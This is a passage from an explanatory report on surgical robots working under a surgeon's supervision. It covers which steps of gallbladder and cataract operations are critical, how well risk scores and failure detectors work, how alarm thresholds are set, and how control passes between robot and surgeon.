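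How often surgeons achieve the critical view also matters, because a robot that is not allowed to clip without it will need a decision from the surgeon whenever it is missing. Brunt and colleagues cite success in 90 to 95 percent of attempts, but other studies report lower rates. *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety* (Addasi, Al-Sabe' and colleagues, 2025) reports it in 103 of 150 operations at a hospital in Jordan, based on the surgeons' own notes. *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a study from south-eastern Mexico, reports a satisfactory view in 54.7 percent of cases, with lower rates in more severe disease. The surgeon might therefore have to choose another course in about 5 to 45 percent of operations.

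### Cataract surgery and the back of the capsule

In cataract surgery, it is harder to identify a single dangerous moment. The surgeon tears a round opening, about 5 mm across, in the front of the lens capsule. If the tear runs outwards, it can spread to the back of the capsule, and the surgeon has seconds to redirect it. This step is critical by all four tests, yet lasers already perform it using a plan the surgeon has approved. A machine can be well suited to a critical step if the surgeon can check the important decisions beforehand.

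Breaking up and removing the lens is harder to approve in advance. The ultrasound tip works within a few millimetres of the capsule's rear wall and sucks in fluid. When a fragment blocking the tip suddenly clears, the pressure drops and the rear wall can jump towards the tip and tear in a fraction of a second. The gel behind the lens may then come forward, pieces of the old lens may sink towards the retina, and the new lens may no longer fit where the surgeon intended. The patient may need a second operation and faces a higher risk of infection and retinal detachment. Such tears happen in roughly 1 in 100 routine operations.

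In gallbladder surgery, a surgeon can prevent the worst error by inspecting the ducts before cutting. No single inspection can protect the rear lens capsule in cataract surgery, because the instrument tip stays close to it for minutes and the risk often rises as the last lens fragments are removed. Either the surgeon has to watch this whole part of the operation, or the robot has to react to a moving capsule faster than a surgeon could.

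### When a routine step becomes critical

A step that is easy in one patient can be dangerous in another. Inflammation makes the tissue around the gallbladder swell and bleed, and repeated attacks leave scars that pull the ducts together. Burns and colleagues report odds of bile duct injury 1.74 times higher in patients with an acutely inflamed gallbladder, although the body of their paper gives a lower figure, apparently copied from the result for male patients. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025) reports major injuries in 0.1 percent of planned operations and 0.3 percent of emergency ones.

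Unusual anatomy is a different hazard because the tissue may look healthy. Some patients have a very short cystic duct, or an artery to the liver that crosses in front of the main bile duct. *Anatomical Schemata Revealed by the Critical View of Safety Approach* lists the extra structures surgeons may find while clearing the triangle, including a second cystic artery, an artery to the liver that loops close to the gallbladder, and a stray duct from the liver's right side. Clipping a second cystic artery is usually harmless, but clipping the stray duct can block drainage from part of the liver.

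Such variants are common. Peregrin reports an estimate that only about half of patients have typical ducts outside the liver, though many variations don't affect the operation. Burns and colleagues include a study of 1,289 patients who had scans of their ducts, in which the odds of injury were about 16 times as high for patients with unusual ducts. The study had only about eight injuries, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 84.

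In cataract surgery, a small pupil hides the edge of the capsule, so the surgeon has less room and a worse view for every later step. Weak lens fibres let the whole capsule shift when an instrument pushes on it, and turning the lens, normally a routine step, can tear the capsule loose. A dense lens needs more ultrasound close to the back of the capsule. The surgeon can see many of these problems in the clinic, but some appear only during the operation. For example, men who take tamsulosin for an enlarged prostate may begin with a wide pupil that shrinks halfway through. A surgeon who asks about the drug beforehand can prepare for this but can't predict when it will start.

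### How well scores predict trouble

A hospital could try to use the robot only for patients whose operations are likely to be easy. For gallbladder surgery, dozens of scores can help predict this. The Nassar preoperative score, one of the better known, gives a total of up to 19 points for age, sex, general health, diagnosis, a thick gallbladder wall, a wide bile duct, an earlier endoscopic procedure on the ducts and the urgency of admission.

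In *Validation of the Nassar Preoperative Risk Scale to Predict Intraoperative Difficulty*, Roy, Kumar and colleagues (2026) calculated the score for 572 patients at a hospital in eastern India. The operating surgeons, who did not know the scores, then graded the difficulty of each operation, and 73 were difficult. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.884, which means that about 88 percent of the time, a randomly chosen patient with a difficult operation would score higher than a randomly chosen patient with an easy one. Chance would give 50 percent.

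That sounds good enough to sort patients for a robot. The counts behind it, worked out from the paper's percentages, are less comfortable:

| Patients the hospital sends to the robot | Number, out of 572 | Difficult operations among them |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 8 | 455 | 17 |
| Score below 7 | 344 | 7 |
| Score below 6 | 157 | 2 |

With Roy and colleagues' preferred threshold of 8, the robot would operate on most patients, and about one in 27 of those operations would involve a difficult gallbladder. Of the 117 patients with a score of 8 or more, 61 had an easy operation. A stricter threshold of 6 would exclude nearly all the difficult cases, but it would also exclude almost three-quarters of all patients, most of whom would have had an easy operation.

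These figures probably overstate the score's accuracy. Roy and colleagues chose the threshold and tested it on the same patients, included no emergencies and excluded operations by less experienced surgeons. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Botoncea, Cosma and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies of such tools, reports an AUC of 0.789 when the score's developers tested it on a separate group. Only four of the 59 studies tested a new tool on patients from elsewhere, and none compared patients whose care followed a score with patients who had usual care. Newer machine-learning models reached AUCs of about 0.87 on patients outside their training data, but they predict different things in different groups, so nobody can say that they are better.

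The studies define difficulty differently. Some predict a long operation, others a switch to open surgery or a failure to achieve the critical view. A long operation may still be safe, and switching to open surgery may be the safest choice. Low-risk patients can also be injured. In Mullens and colleagues' data, the low-risk third had bile duct injuries after keyhole surgery at nearly half the rate of the high-risk third. Their risk groups reflect complications in general rather than difficult anatomy, but these injuries are still a reason for caution about any plan that leaves low-risk patients entirely to a robot.

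Looking inside the abdomen gives better information. Nassar's separate operative scale grades the gallbladder, the tissue around its duct and artery, and the adhesions that tie it to other organs. *Utilisation of an operative difficulty grading scale for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Griffiths, Hodson and colleagues, 2019) tested the scale in two groups of 8,820 and 4,089 patients. Complications within 30 days rose from 7.6 percent at the easiest grade to 24.4 percent at the hardest. In the larger group, the AUC for conversion to open surgery was 0.903. *Intra-operative gallbladder scoring predicts conversion of laparoscopic to open cholecystectomy* (Sugrue, Coccolini and colleagues, 2019) tested a different score, out of 10, in 504 patients from 16 countries and found a lower AUC of 0.772.

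Both results need some care because the same surgeon who grades a gallbladder as terrible also decides whether to open the abdomen. Some of the findings also appear only after dissection begins. Still, a surgeon who looked at each patient for a minute at the start could take over some of the 17 difficult operations that the preoperative score would have assigned to the robot.

### Surgeons disagree about what is critical

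The line between the critical and non-critical parts of an operation is subjective, as Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit (2022) point out in *Double trouble with double-booking*. A hospital planning supervised autonomy may therefore find no agreed list of critical steps to adopt. Surgeons have had a practical reason to write one, because Medicare pays a supervising surgeon in a teaching hospital only if that surgeon is present for the critical portions.

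Porter, Laratta and colleagues (2019) measured the disagreement in *Defining the Critical Elements of the Most Common Arthroscopic Procedures*. They divided four keyhole operations on the knee and shoulder into steps and smaller elements, and asked surgeons which ones required their direct supervision. They contacted 2,016 surgeons, and 343 answered. They called an element critical if more than half the respondents chose it.

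Most respondents agreed about the steps at the extremes. In reconstruction of the anterior cruciate ligament, a ligament in the knee, 98 percent chose placing the bone tunnels for the new ligament as critical, and 19 percent chose closing up. They were almost evenly split on the steps in the middle. Because a step needed a majority to count as critical, a difference of about two percentage points made inspecting the joint with the camera critical in the ligament operation, with 52 percent of the votes, but not in repair of a torn shoulder tendon, with 49.9 percent.

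The answers about parts of a step are more useful for robotics. For the bone tunnels, 94 percent of surgeons said they had to supervise the choice of position, but only 61 percent said they had to supervise the drilling. For the tendon repair, 87 percent said they had to supervise the decision about where the stitches go, and 62 to 76 percent said they had to supervise passing them, depending on the instrument. Many surgeons evidently consider the decision more critical than the movement that carries it out, which suits an arrangement where the surgeon marks the position and the robot drills.

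Opinions also varied with who was helping. In the ligament operation, 32 percent of surgeons whose first assistant was usually a trainee surgeon considered making the openings critical, compared with 62 percent of those who worked with a physician assistant or nurse practitioner. The two groups differed in other ways, so the assistant may not be the whole reason, but it makes sense that a surgeon's answer depends on who would otherwise do the step. Likewise, a step that any trainee can do safely may be critical for a robot that cannot detect its own failures, so a robot's list of critical steps should depend on its own record at each one and change when its software does.

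### Turning the analysis into hold points

A hold point is a place fixed in advance where the robot must stop until the surgeon approves. Builders use the same idea when an inspector must approve the steel reinforcement before anyone pours concrete over it. The pause before clipping the cystic duct is already an informal hold point. Guideline Central's *Prevention of Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy* lists the pause as best practice, though the evidence is insufficient for a formal recommendation. Michael Brunt, who led the work on the guideline, told Peregrin that surgeons should pause more often before taking steps they can't undo.

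For a robot removing a gallbladder, the plan might contain three:

1. After the first look inside, before any dissection, the surgeon grades the inflammation and adhesions and decides whether the robot should continue.
2. Before the first clip, the robot shows the ducts from the front and from behind. The surgeon checks the three criteria, then approves the clips, asks for more dissection, orders an X-ray of the ducts, or takes over.
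3. Before each cut, the surgeon confirms that the clips are secure and on the right tube, since this is the last moment at which a mistake is easy to correct.

Each hold point should come where the patient can safely wait, because the surgeon may be busy elsewhere. It is usually safe to leave an undisturbed gallbladder for several minutes, but not a bleeding artery. The plan must also specify what the surgeon will see, what counts as a pass and what happens after a fail. When surgeons cannot achieve the critical view, the usual advice is to stop trying to remove the whole gallbladder. They can remove part of it and leave the part nearest the ducts, or drain it and finish another day. In Addasi and colleagues' study, the surgeons removed the whole gallbladder in every patient, including the 47 without a recorded critical view. None had a bile duct injury, but at the usual rate, less than one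 injury would be expected in 150 patients.

Hold points can vary by patient. A patient whose scan shows an aberrant bile duct might need the surgeon for the whole dissection, and one with a small pupil might need an extra hold point before the robot opens the lens capsule.

A robot can enforce a pause more reliably than people do. The consultants in Jordan paused to confirm the view in only 59 percent of their operations. But a robot can't make the surgeon look carefully. Brunt told Peregrin that videos of bile duct injuries look much alike and show a surgeon who has misread the anatomy. A supervisor who has not watched the dissection might notice the mistake, as a second surgeon might, but might also accept a misleading view. SAGES recommends asking a second surgeon for help in difficult cases.

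A more basic limit of a fixed list is that it covers only dangers that someone foresaw and could assign to a place in the sequence. The robot could burn the main bile duct while clearing the triangle, well before it reaches the hold point that protects that duct. Brunt and colleagues found one report of an injury during an attempt to achieve the critical view. A plan made the day before also cannot include the improvisation and on-the-spot decisions that *Ethics in the operating room* (Agledahl and Pedersen, 2024) describes as part of surgery.

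SAGES advises surgeons to stop before they enter a zone of significant risk. The warning signs are that the surgeon cannot bring the anatomy into view, or that bleeding, inflammation or scarring has halted the dissection. These signs can appear early or late in the operation, so a surgeon who returns only for the scheduled hold points may be with another patient when they do.

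## Detecting during the operation that a step has become critical

If the anatomy becomes confusing while the surgeon is with another patient, software has to alert the surgeon in time to act. Engineers have built several kinds of detector that might do this, mostly for other purposes, such as documenting operations or testing household robots. Nobody seems to have tried using one to alert a surgeon supervising several surgical robots.

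| Detector | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Phase recognition | Video from inside the patient | The stage the operation has reached |
| Critical-view check | Video of the ducts before the first clip | Whether the view meets each of the three criteria |
| Detectors of bleeding, anatomy or unfamiliar images | Single images or short clips | A marked area, or a score for how unusual the image is |
| Disagreement between policies | The movements that several policies propose | A score for how far apart the proposals are |
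| Monitors of progress, force and tissue movement | Images, commands and sensor readings over time | A score for how far events depart from a normal run |

### Which stage the operation has reached

Phase recognition software identifies from video which stage an operation has reached. It could alert the surgeon a few minutes before a critical step. It could also be used to check the robot. If the robot's task list has reached clipping but the software still identifies dissection, one of them is wrong and the robot should stop.

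Detecting critical steps in gallbladder removal once seemed nearly solved. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that software labelled the phases of the operation with 89 percent accuracy on videos from five hospitals. Surgeons who labelled the same kind of video agreed with each other 90 percent of the time.

A more recent competition gave worse results. Rueckert, Rauber and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative validation of surgical phase recognition, instrument keypoint estimation*, compared seven teams' software on complete gallbladder operations from three hospitals. The best team's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was 69.1 percent, and it ranged from 42 to 81 percent across the five test videos. Clipping and cutting, the phase a supervisor most needs to catch, was the hardest to recognise. On average, the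 software labelled only 30 percent of it correctly and usually mistook the rest for the dissection before it or the peeling of the gallbladder off the liver after it. The competition provided only eight training videos, so more data would probably help.

Phases can be harder to recognise in other operations. *Surg-R1* (2026) describes a model that was 80.9 percent accurate on a standard set of gallbladder videos but only 49.9 percent accurate on gastric bypass, where the same action, such as firing a stapler, occurs in several phases. In robotic removal of the oesophagus, the best model in *Automatic recognition of anatomical structures and surgical phases* labelled 82.8 percent of frames correctly, and most of its errors were near phase changes. Hold points tend to fall at these changes, so a hospital shouldn't use phase recognition alone to trigger them, and the robot's own task list is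 a more dependable trigger.

Accuracy often falls when the software moves to a new hospital, where the cameras, instruments and habits differ. In *Inter-hospital transferability of AI* (Renz-Kiefel, Lünse and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on one hospital's own videos of gallbladder operations reached about 79.7 percent accuracy there. A model trained only on 104 public videos from elsewhere did significantly worse, and training on both sets gave the best result. The drop can be extreme, as in the rabbit appendectomies, where the phase predictor agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 percent of control steps.

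The loss of accuracy on videos from a new hospital can also be small. *Development of an AI-driven digital assistance system for real-time safety evaluation* describes a liver surgery model that scored 91 percent at first and 89.5 percent on 122 videos from a hospital that had supplied no training data. But a small average loss can hide a large one in a single step. *LungSurg* reports that the software's overall accuracy on operations to remove a lobe of the lung fell only from 76.0 to 71.5 percent on outside videos, while its accuracy on the handling of the bronchus, the airway the surgeon has to close, fell from 87.2 to 67.8 percent. A hospital would need to test the software's accuracy on each step, using its own videos, before relying on it.

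### Checking the critical view before the first clip

Automated assessment of the critical view of safety checks whether the surgeon or robot has exposed the ducts well enough to clip them, which is a narrower and more useful question. The largest public test is *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (2025). Its organisers collected 1,000 videos from 54 institutions. Three trained experts judged each video, which showed the 90 seconds before the first clip. Thirteen teams then submitted software.

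The best team scored 69.1 on mean average precision, where 100 would mean that the software ranked every frame that met a criterion above every frame that did not. The organisers also tested groups of videos from particular countries, cameras and types of surgery, and took the second-lowest group score. By that measure, the same team scored 57.7 and the highest score was 59.1. All these scores may be too high, because the organisers left out operations in which the surgeon changed plan when continuing was unsafe.

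One of the leading teams was from Theator, a company whose software already runs in some hospitals. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) compared the software's output with the majority opinion of three surgeons in 279 operations in Tel Aviv. The software confirmed 144 of the 207 views the surgeons judged adequate, a sensitivity of 69.6 percent. It wrongly accepted 10 of the 72 views they judged inadequate, a specificity of 86.1 percent. It was less accurate when the gallbladder was severely inflamed. The surgeons also found the task hard, and all three agreed in only 75 percent of operations.

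If a robot had been allowed to proceed without the surgeon whenever this software confirmed the view, it would have proceeded in 154 operations, 10 of them with an inadequate view. It would have called the surgeon in the other 125, about half the time unnecessarily.

That error rate depends heavily on the patients. In Tel Aviv, 74 percent of operations had an adequate view, compared with 21 percent of the 300 test videos in the SAGES challenge. If the software misjudged adequate and inadequate views as often on the challenge's test videos as it did in Tel Aviv, about 43 percent of its confirmations would be wrong, instead of 6 percent. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, tested a different system on those videos and found a similar proportion of wrong confirmations, 25 of 54.

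Small live trials have had better results. *The digital scalpel* cites a series of planned operations in which the software's assessments matched the experts' every time. It also warns that almost all the evidence comes from single hospitals and from gallbladders with little inflammation, the cases in which a good surgeon least needs help. For now, the software could provide a second check at the hold point before clipping, but it should not replace the surgeon's approval.

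### Bleeding, unusual anatomy and unfamiliar images

Much of the danger in an operation comes at unpredictable times. A bleeding detector is trained on video in which people have marked bleeding, and it marks the area or raises an alarm when it finds a similar pattern. Serious bleeding is rare, so there are few examples to train on. The detector also has to distinguish fresh bleeding from old pooled blood, and it cannot detect blood that collects outside the camera's view. Performance figures from more than one hospital are hard to find. The most useful figure for a supervisor would be the number of seconds between the start of bleeding and the alarm.

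Other software colours in the organs and ducts on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) reports that this software matches or beats most human raters for some structures, at close to live speed, but can miss anatomy that tissue or instruments keep hiding. It may also mislabel unusual anatomy. If it has been trained only on a cystic duct, a cystic artery and a main duct, it may label a stray duct as one of those three.

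An out-of-distribution detector is trained on ordinary images, without examples of each danger, and gives higher scores to images unlike them. It could pick up a rare variant that nobody thought to label. But harmless novelty, such as a new brand of clip applier or a smear on the lens, can also trigger it. It can also miss failures in which every image looks ordinary. If tissue slips out of a gripper, for instance, an image of the empty gripper next to the tissue is normal, and only the sequence shows that something went wrong.

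### Disagreement between policies

A detector can measure how uncertain the robot's own policy is about what to do next, instead of judging the scene. In an early test in 2018, Hamed Saeidi, Axel Krieger and colleagues from the team behind STAR had the robot cut along a line partly hidden by blood. The system divided control between the robot and a human operator according to its confidence in each. In 2021 Michael Kam, Saeidi, Krieger and colleagues used the same idea for stitching artificial tissue. The robot placed a stitch by itself when its confidence score was high and otherwise asked the operator to check the position. It correctly predicted whether a stitch would succeed about 95 percent of the time. Operator help on about a quarter of the stitches raised correct placement from 85 to 98 percent.

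Also in 2021, Ryan Hoque and colleagues at Berkeley published ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot requests help for two separate reasons, novelty and risk. To measure novelty, the method trains several copies of the policy and compares the movements they propose. The copies propose similar movements in familiar scenes but tend to differ in unfamiliar ones, which their training did not cover. To measure risk, a separate model estimates the chance that the robot will finish the task from its present position. A familiar scene can still be risky. A needle near the edge of a vessel, for example, may leave little room for error. The designer can also choose how often the robot may request help, and ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds to match.

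Surgical researchers have since measured disagreement among a set of policies, known as an ensemble, in learned systems. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) describes a robot that returns control to the surgeon when the policies disagree too much. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tests uncertainty estimates on a da Vinci research robot that moves soft tissue. It argues that when people must decide when to step in, they have to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. A robot that signals when it needs help could make this unnecessary.

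Running several policies takes more computing power, so some newer detectors look for inconsistency in a single policy. Many robots with learned policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. *FailureSpot* (2026) includes a comparison with a method that measures how much two successive plans disagree where they overlap, since a robot that keeps changing its plan is probably having difficulty. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a signal that catches many failures, including dangerous behaviour, with another that does not depend on erratic movement and so can warn earlier.

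All these methods use signals based only on the robot's planned actions, which can miss failures caused by what happens afterwards, as Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. For example, the cables that move surgical instruments stretch and lag, so the tip may not go where the policy sent it. The policies can then all produce the same correct command even though the instrument moves incorrectly.

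### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Most of these detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the surgeon gets an alarm. A common method is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from successful runs and limits how often normal runs trigger an alarm.

The version that Huang and colleagues used works as follows:

1. The team records N successful runs of the task and notes the highest score in each run.
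2. It chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, such as 5 percent.
3. It sorts the N peak scores from lowest to highest.
4. The threshold is the k-th score in that order, where k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 39 successful runs and α = 0.05, k is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the threshold is the second-highest peak. If a 40th successful run comes from the same conditions as the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the order. It sets off the alarm only if it takes one of the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 40, or 5 percent. This result does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is, which is much of the method's appeal.

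The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that this kind of calibration does not guarantee the detection of failures.

The 5 percent is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs a team might have recorded. With 39 runs, about one set in eleven would give an actual false-alarm rate above 10 percent by chance. More runs reduce this risk.

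The most serious limit for surgery is that the new run must resemble the old ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee depends on this condition, which statisticians call exchangeability and which means that shuffling the old and new runs together would not change the probabilities. If a hospital calibrates a detector on planned operations and then uses it on an emergency patient with an inflamed gallbladder, the score may be high even when the robot is working well, and the guarantee no longer limits false alarms to 5 percent. The hospital could add operations on inflamed gallbladders to the calibration runs, but that would raise the threshold for everyone and make failures in easy patients harder to detect. *SAFECAST* (2026) explores training and calibrating detectors on deliberately altered scenes so that they cope better with change.

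The guarantee can mislead even when the mix of patients stays the same, because the limit applies to all patients together. Xiang and colleagues used conformal prediction to keep wrong confirmations of the critical view at about 10 percent of inadequate views. The overall rate was 10.5 percent, close to the target. But among the 39 disputed videos, where one of the three experts had accepted the inadequate view, the software wrongly confirmed 8, or 21 percent.

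Better software could make this worse. If the software stops making errors on obviously inadequate views but its overall error rate stays at 10 percent, more of its errors must fall on disputed views. Xiang and colleagues prove this for an idealised panel of experts. The 11 models they compared followed the same trend, though there were too few data to be sure of it.

To fix this, they applied the 10 percent limit separately to disputed videos, to different countries and camera makers, and to confirmations that came too early. Wrong confirmations of disputed views fell to 2 of 39. The protection also held when they left whole countries and camera makers out of the calibration data. But the software now confirmed only 10 percent of adequate views in time, down from 35 percent, so a surgeon would still have had to check nearly every patient.

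Separate limits also require enough patients in each group. To certify with 90 percent confidence that a group's error rate is below 10 percent, a team needs at least 22 cases with no errors. For a limit of 1 percent, it needs 230. A hospital could collect 230 cases of inflamed gallbladder, but it might never see 230 patients with the same stray duct.

### Watching the results of each movement

A results monitor compares what happened with what should have happened. STAR's 3 mm limit on tissue movement is a simple example. It needs no learning and is easy to explain, but it applies only to the markers the team placed.

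Huang and colleagues built a more general version for learned surgical policies. They trained a model on successful demonstrations to learn how the image normally changes after a given movement. During a task, the model takes the last few images and the commands sent to the robot, then scores how far the next image departs from the normal change. For example, the score rises if the robot closes its gripper and pulls but the tissue does not move with it. Training requires no examples of failure, which are scarce in surgery.

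The team tested the detector on four tasks. Two were simulated: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post. In the other two, a real da Vinci research robot pulled back tissue and inserted a shunt, a small tube. Of the 320 failures, 90 happened naturally and the team caused 230, for example by opening the gripper, moving the tissue, freezing the camera or adding blood to the image. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6 percent of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent. Across four training runs with different random starting points, it caught an average of 93.4 percent of failures, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent. For the failures it caught, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began.

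This is the strongest result among the detectors here that were built for surgical robots. One second is fast enough for many problems but may be too slow if a blade is already closing. The tasks were short and done on a bench, and the team set a separate threshold for each task and camera. False alarms would also add up over a whole operation. If each of SRT-H's 17 gallbladder tasks had an independent 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 35 percent of operations would have at least one.

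Some failures involve no odd movement. A robot might brush smoothly at the same piece of fat for ten minutes to no effect. Progress monitors are meant to catch these failures by estimating whether the task is getting closer to completion. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes the aim as a trade-off between raising few false alarms in successful runs and detecting failures early. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) observes that a detector that raises an alarm immediately in every run has an excellent detection time but is useless. A progress monitor can also flag a difficult step as a failure, because careful dissection of a scarred gallbladder is slow even when it is going well.

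Force sensors can provide information that a camera may not. A sudden rise in pull can mean that tissue is about to tear, and a sudden drop can mean that it has torn. But the normal range varies between patients, and a scarred gallbladder may need a pull that would tear a healthy one. A threshold low enough to protect fragile tissue would therefore raise frequent alarms in tough tissue.

### How many false alarms a surgeon would get

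Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Take 100 operations of 20 minutes each, with a detector that checks once a minute. That makes 2,000 checks. Suppose 5 of them fall on a true critical event, and that the detector has 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity:

- Of the 5 checks on a true event, it raises an alarm on 5 × 0.95 = 4.75.
- Of the other 1,995, it raises a false alarm on 1,995 × 0.05 = about 100.

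The detector catches nearly every event, but only one alarm in 22 is real. A surgeon supervising one robot gets about one false alarm per operation, which is tolerable because the surgeon is already watching.

With four robots running without a break, the same 100 operations take a little over eight hours. The surgeon would get a false alarm every five minutes and a real one less than once every hour and a half. If each false alarm took a minute to check, checking them would take up a fifth of the surgeon's time.

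Raising the threshold reduces interruptions but makes the detector miss more events. The table assumes that the detector's scores for safe and critical moments follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a single threshold gives both 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Events caught, out of 5 | False alarms in 100 operations | Average gap between false alarms with four robots |
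|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 5.0 | 399 | About 1 minute |
| 90% | 98% | 4.9 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| 95% | 95% | 4.75 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 83% | 4.2 | 20 | 25 minutes |
| 99.9% | 58% | 2.9 | 2 | About 4 hours |

Every threshold in the table has a serious drawback. At 99 percent specificity, the surgeon gets a manageable 20 false alarms a day, but the detector misses almost one event in five. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed event would do, so it should differ between steps. A high threshold makes sense while the robot is bagging a gallbladder. When it is dissecting next to the main bile duct, the hospital might accept an alarm every few minutes, or have the surgeon watch that whole part.

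The calculation treats each check as independent, but real checks are not. The detector may raise an alarm every minute throughout an operation on a patient with unusual anatomy, and none for other patients. The total number of alarms could still match the calculation, but the surgeon could respond by taking over that operation or by silencing the alarm, and silencing it would remove the detector's protection from that patient.

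Checking once a minute would also be far too slow to catch bleeding. At ten checks a second, a 20-minute operation has 12,000 checks, so a detector with 99.99 percent specificity would still raise about one false alarm per operation if its errors were independent. Conformal methods that use the highest score in a whole run avoid this problem because their false-alarm rate is per run, not per check, but someone still has to decide how many runs interrupted by false alarms are acceptable.

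### Errors made with high confidence

A detector is least likely to help when the robot is wrong but nothing looks unusual. Suppose a robot mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct. The tissue resembles tissue it has seen before. The policies in an ensemble all propose clipping the same tube, because they learned from the same videos and make the same mistake. The clip closes properly and the operation appears to be progressing well, so monitoring results and progress doesn't reveal the error either. Lowering the alarm threshold would add false alarms long before it caught this error, because the scores are as low as in a normal operation.

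Surgeons make the same kind of error. In the Tel Aviv operations, they recorded an adequate critical view in 59 of the 72 cases in which the experts found it inadequate. Dayan and colleagues suggest that report templates and legal caution explain some of this, but some of the surgeons presumably believed they had the view.

A detector needs evidence that does not share the error's cause to catch a confident error. An X-ray taken after dye is injected into the bile ducts shows where each duct leads, even if scar tissue hides the junction from the camera. A fluorescent dye that collects in bile can make the ducts glow through a thin layer of tissue. In cataract surgery, an optical scan measures the distance to the back of the capsule directly, and a pressure sensor can detect the surge that follows a cleared blockage before the capsule visibly moves. The anaesthetist's monitors are also independent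 of the surgical camera. Pescio and colleagues cite a system that has warned of low blood pressure up to 20 minutes ahead, though it would not show the surgeon what was wrong or where.

The benefit depends on how the hospital combines the signals. Suppose two detectors each have 95 percent sensitivity and specificity, and their errors are independent. If either can raise the alarm, they catch nearly all 5 events in the 100 operations but raise about 195 false alarms. If an alarm requires both, they catch 4.5 events on average, and false alarms fall from 100 with one detector to about 5. This is a much better trade-off than any threshold in the table offers, and a good reason to add a second detector before trying to perfect the first.

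It is hard to make a second model independent of the first if both watch the same video. If both learned from planned operations on uninflamed gallbladders, they will probably fail on the same inflamed ones, and requiring them to agree would give false reassurance. A model trained by another team on other hospitals' patients is somewhat better, and a different physical measurement is better still. But an X-ray of the ducts needs staff, equipment and several minutes, so a robot could not use one to check every alarm. The X-ray is best used at the hold point before the first clip.

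## How control passes between robot and surgeon

After an alarm alerts the surgeon, the robot still has to bring its instruments to a safe hold, and the surgeon has to work out what has happened and take control of instruments that are already inside the body. Once the problem is solved, the robot may take control again. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022), a review of how teams evaluate robots that do parts of an operation, found that studies rarely assess these handoffs. It recommends that a robot in trouble request help as early as possible and then give up control safely. If the surgeon initiates the handoff, the robot should give up control with as little delay as possible.

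### What starts a handoff

A handoff can start at a planned hold point, when the robot requests help, or when the surgeon overrides the robot. Hold points are the easiest because the surgeon knows they are coming and the robot can arrive with its instruments clear of anything fragile. Requests are harder to prepare for because they usually result from a departure from the plan.

In a 2022 patent, *Surgical Robot Evolution and Handoff* (Roh, Esterberg and colleagues), the robot's software calculates a confidence score before each action. If the score is below a threshold, the software prompts the surgeon to take control. Otherwise it announces the action, and the surgeon can override it if it looks unsafe. This is only a design. A surgeon with four patients could not follow an announcement before every action, but announcing only the actions that can't be undone might be practical.

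The surgeon can sometimes help without taking the instruments. In Lee and colleagues' definition of Level 4, a robot that is too uncertain to continue safely may hand over temporarily or ask for more information. For example, the surgeon could tell the robot which of two tubes is the cystic duct, but a hurried answer could cause the injury the request was meant to prevent.

Taking control from a robot needs different rules from handing it back. In the mathematical model in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the human can take control alone, but the robot gets it back only if both agree. The human takes over once the expected cost of leaving the robot in control reaches H/p, where H is a fixed term and p is the human's tendency to step in. If H is 1, a human with p = 0.5 takes over at an expected cost of 2, and one with p = 0.1 at 10. A surgeon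 who is often looking at another patient would resemble the second human, so the operation would have to get much worse before the surgeon took over.

### Why stopping is not always safe

The simplest response to a problem is to freeze every arm. This works well if the instruments are not touching anything, but it can be harmful if they are. No published trial seems to have compared ways of holding instruments still during surgery, so the safer holds in this table are suggestions based on what each instrument is doing.

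| When the robot stops | What freezing could do | A safer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp half closed on an artery | The artery slips out or keeps bleeding | Close fully if the surgeon has approved the target; otherwise reopen |
| Tissue under tension | Breathing adds to the pull until the tissue tears | Ease the pull but keep the grip |
| Active bleeding | Blood hides the source before the surgeon arrives | Keep pressing on the source while someone at the table clears the blood |
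| Needle partway through the bowel | The bowel moves against a rigid needle | Let the needle move with the bowel, or finish the stitch |
| Open scissors around a duct | Little harm while the blades stay still | Stop at once and keep the blades open |
| Ultrasound tip inside the eye | The eye loses its shape if the fluid also stops | Stop the ultrasound and suction but keep fluid flowing in |

Two of these holds require the robot to finish a movement after a fault. That is reasonable if the fault is a lost connection, but dangerous if the robot has misidentified the artery. The right hold therefore depends on why the robot is stopping as well as on the step.

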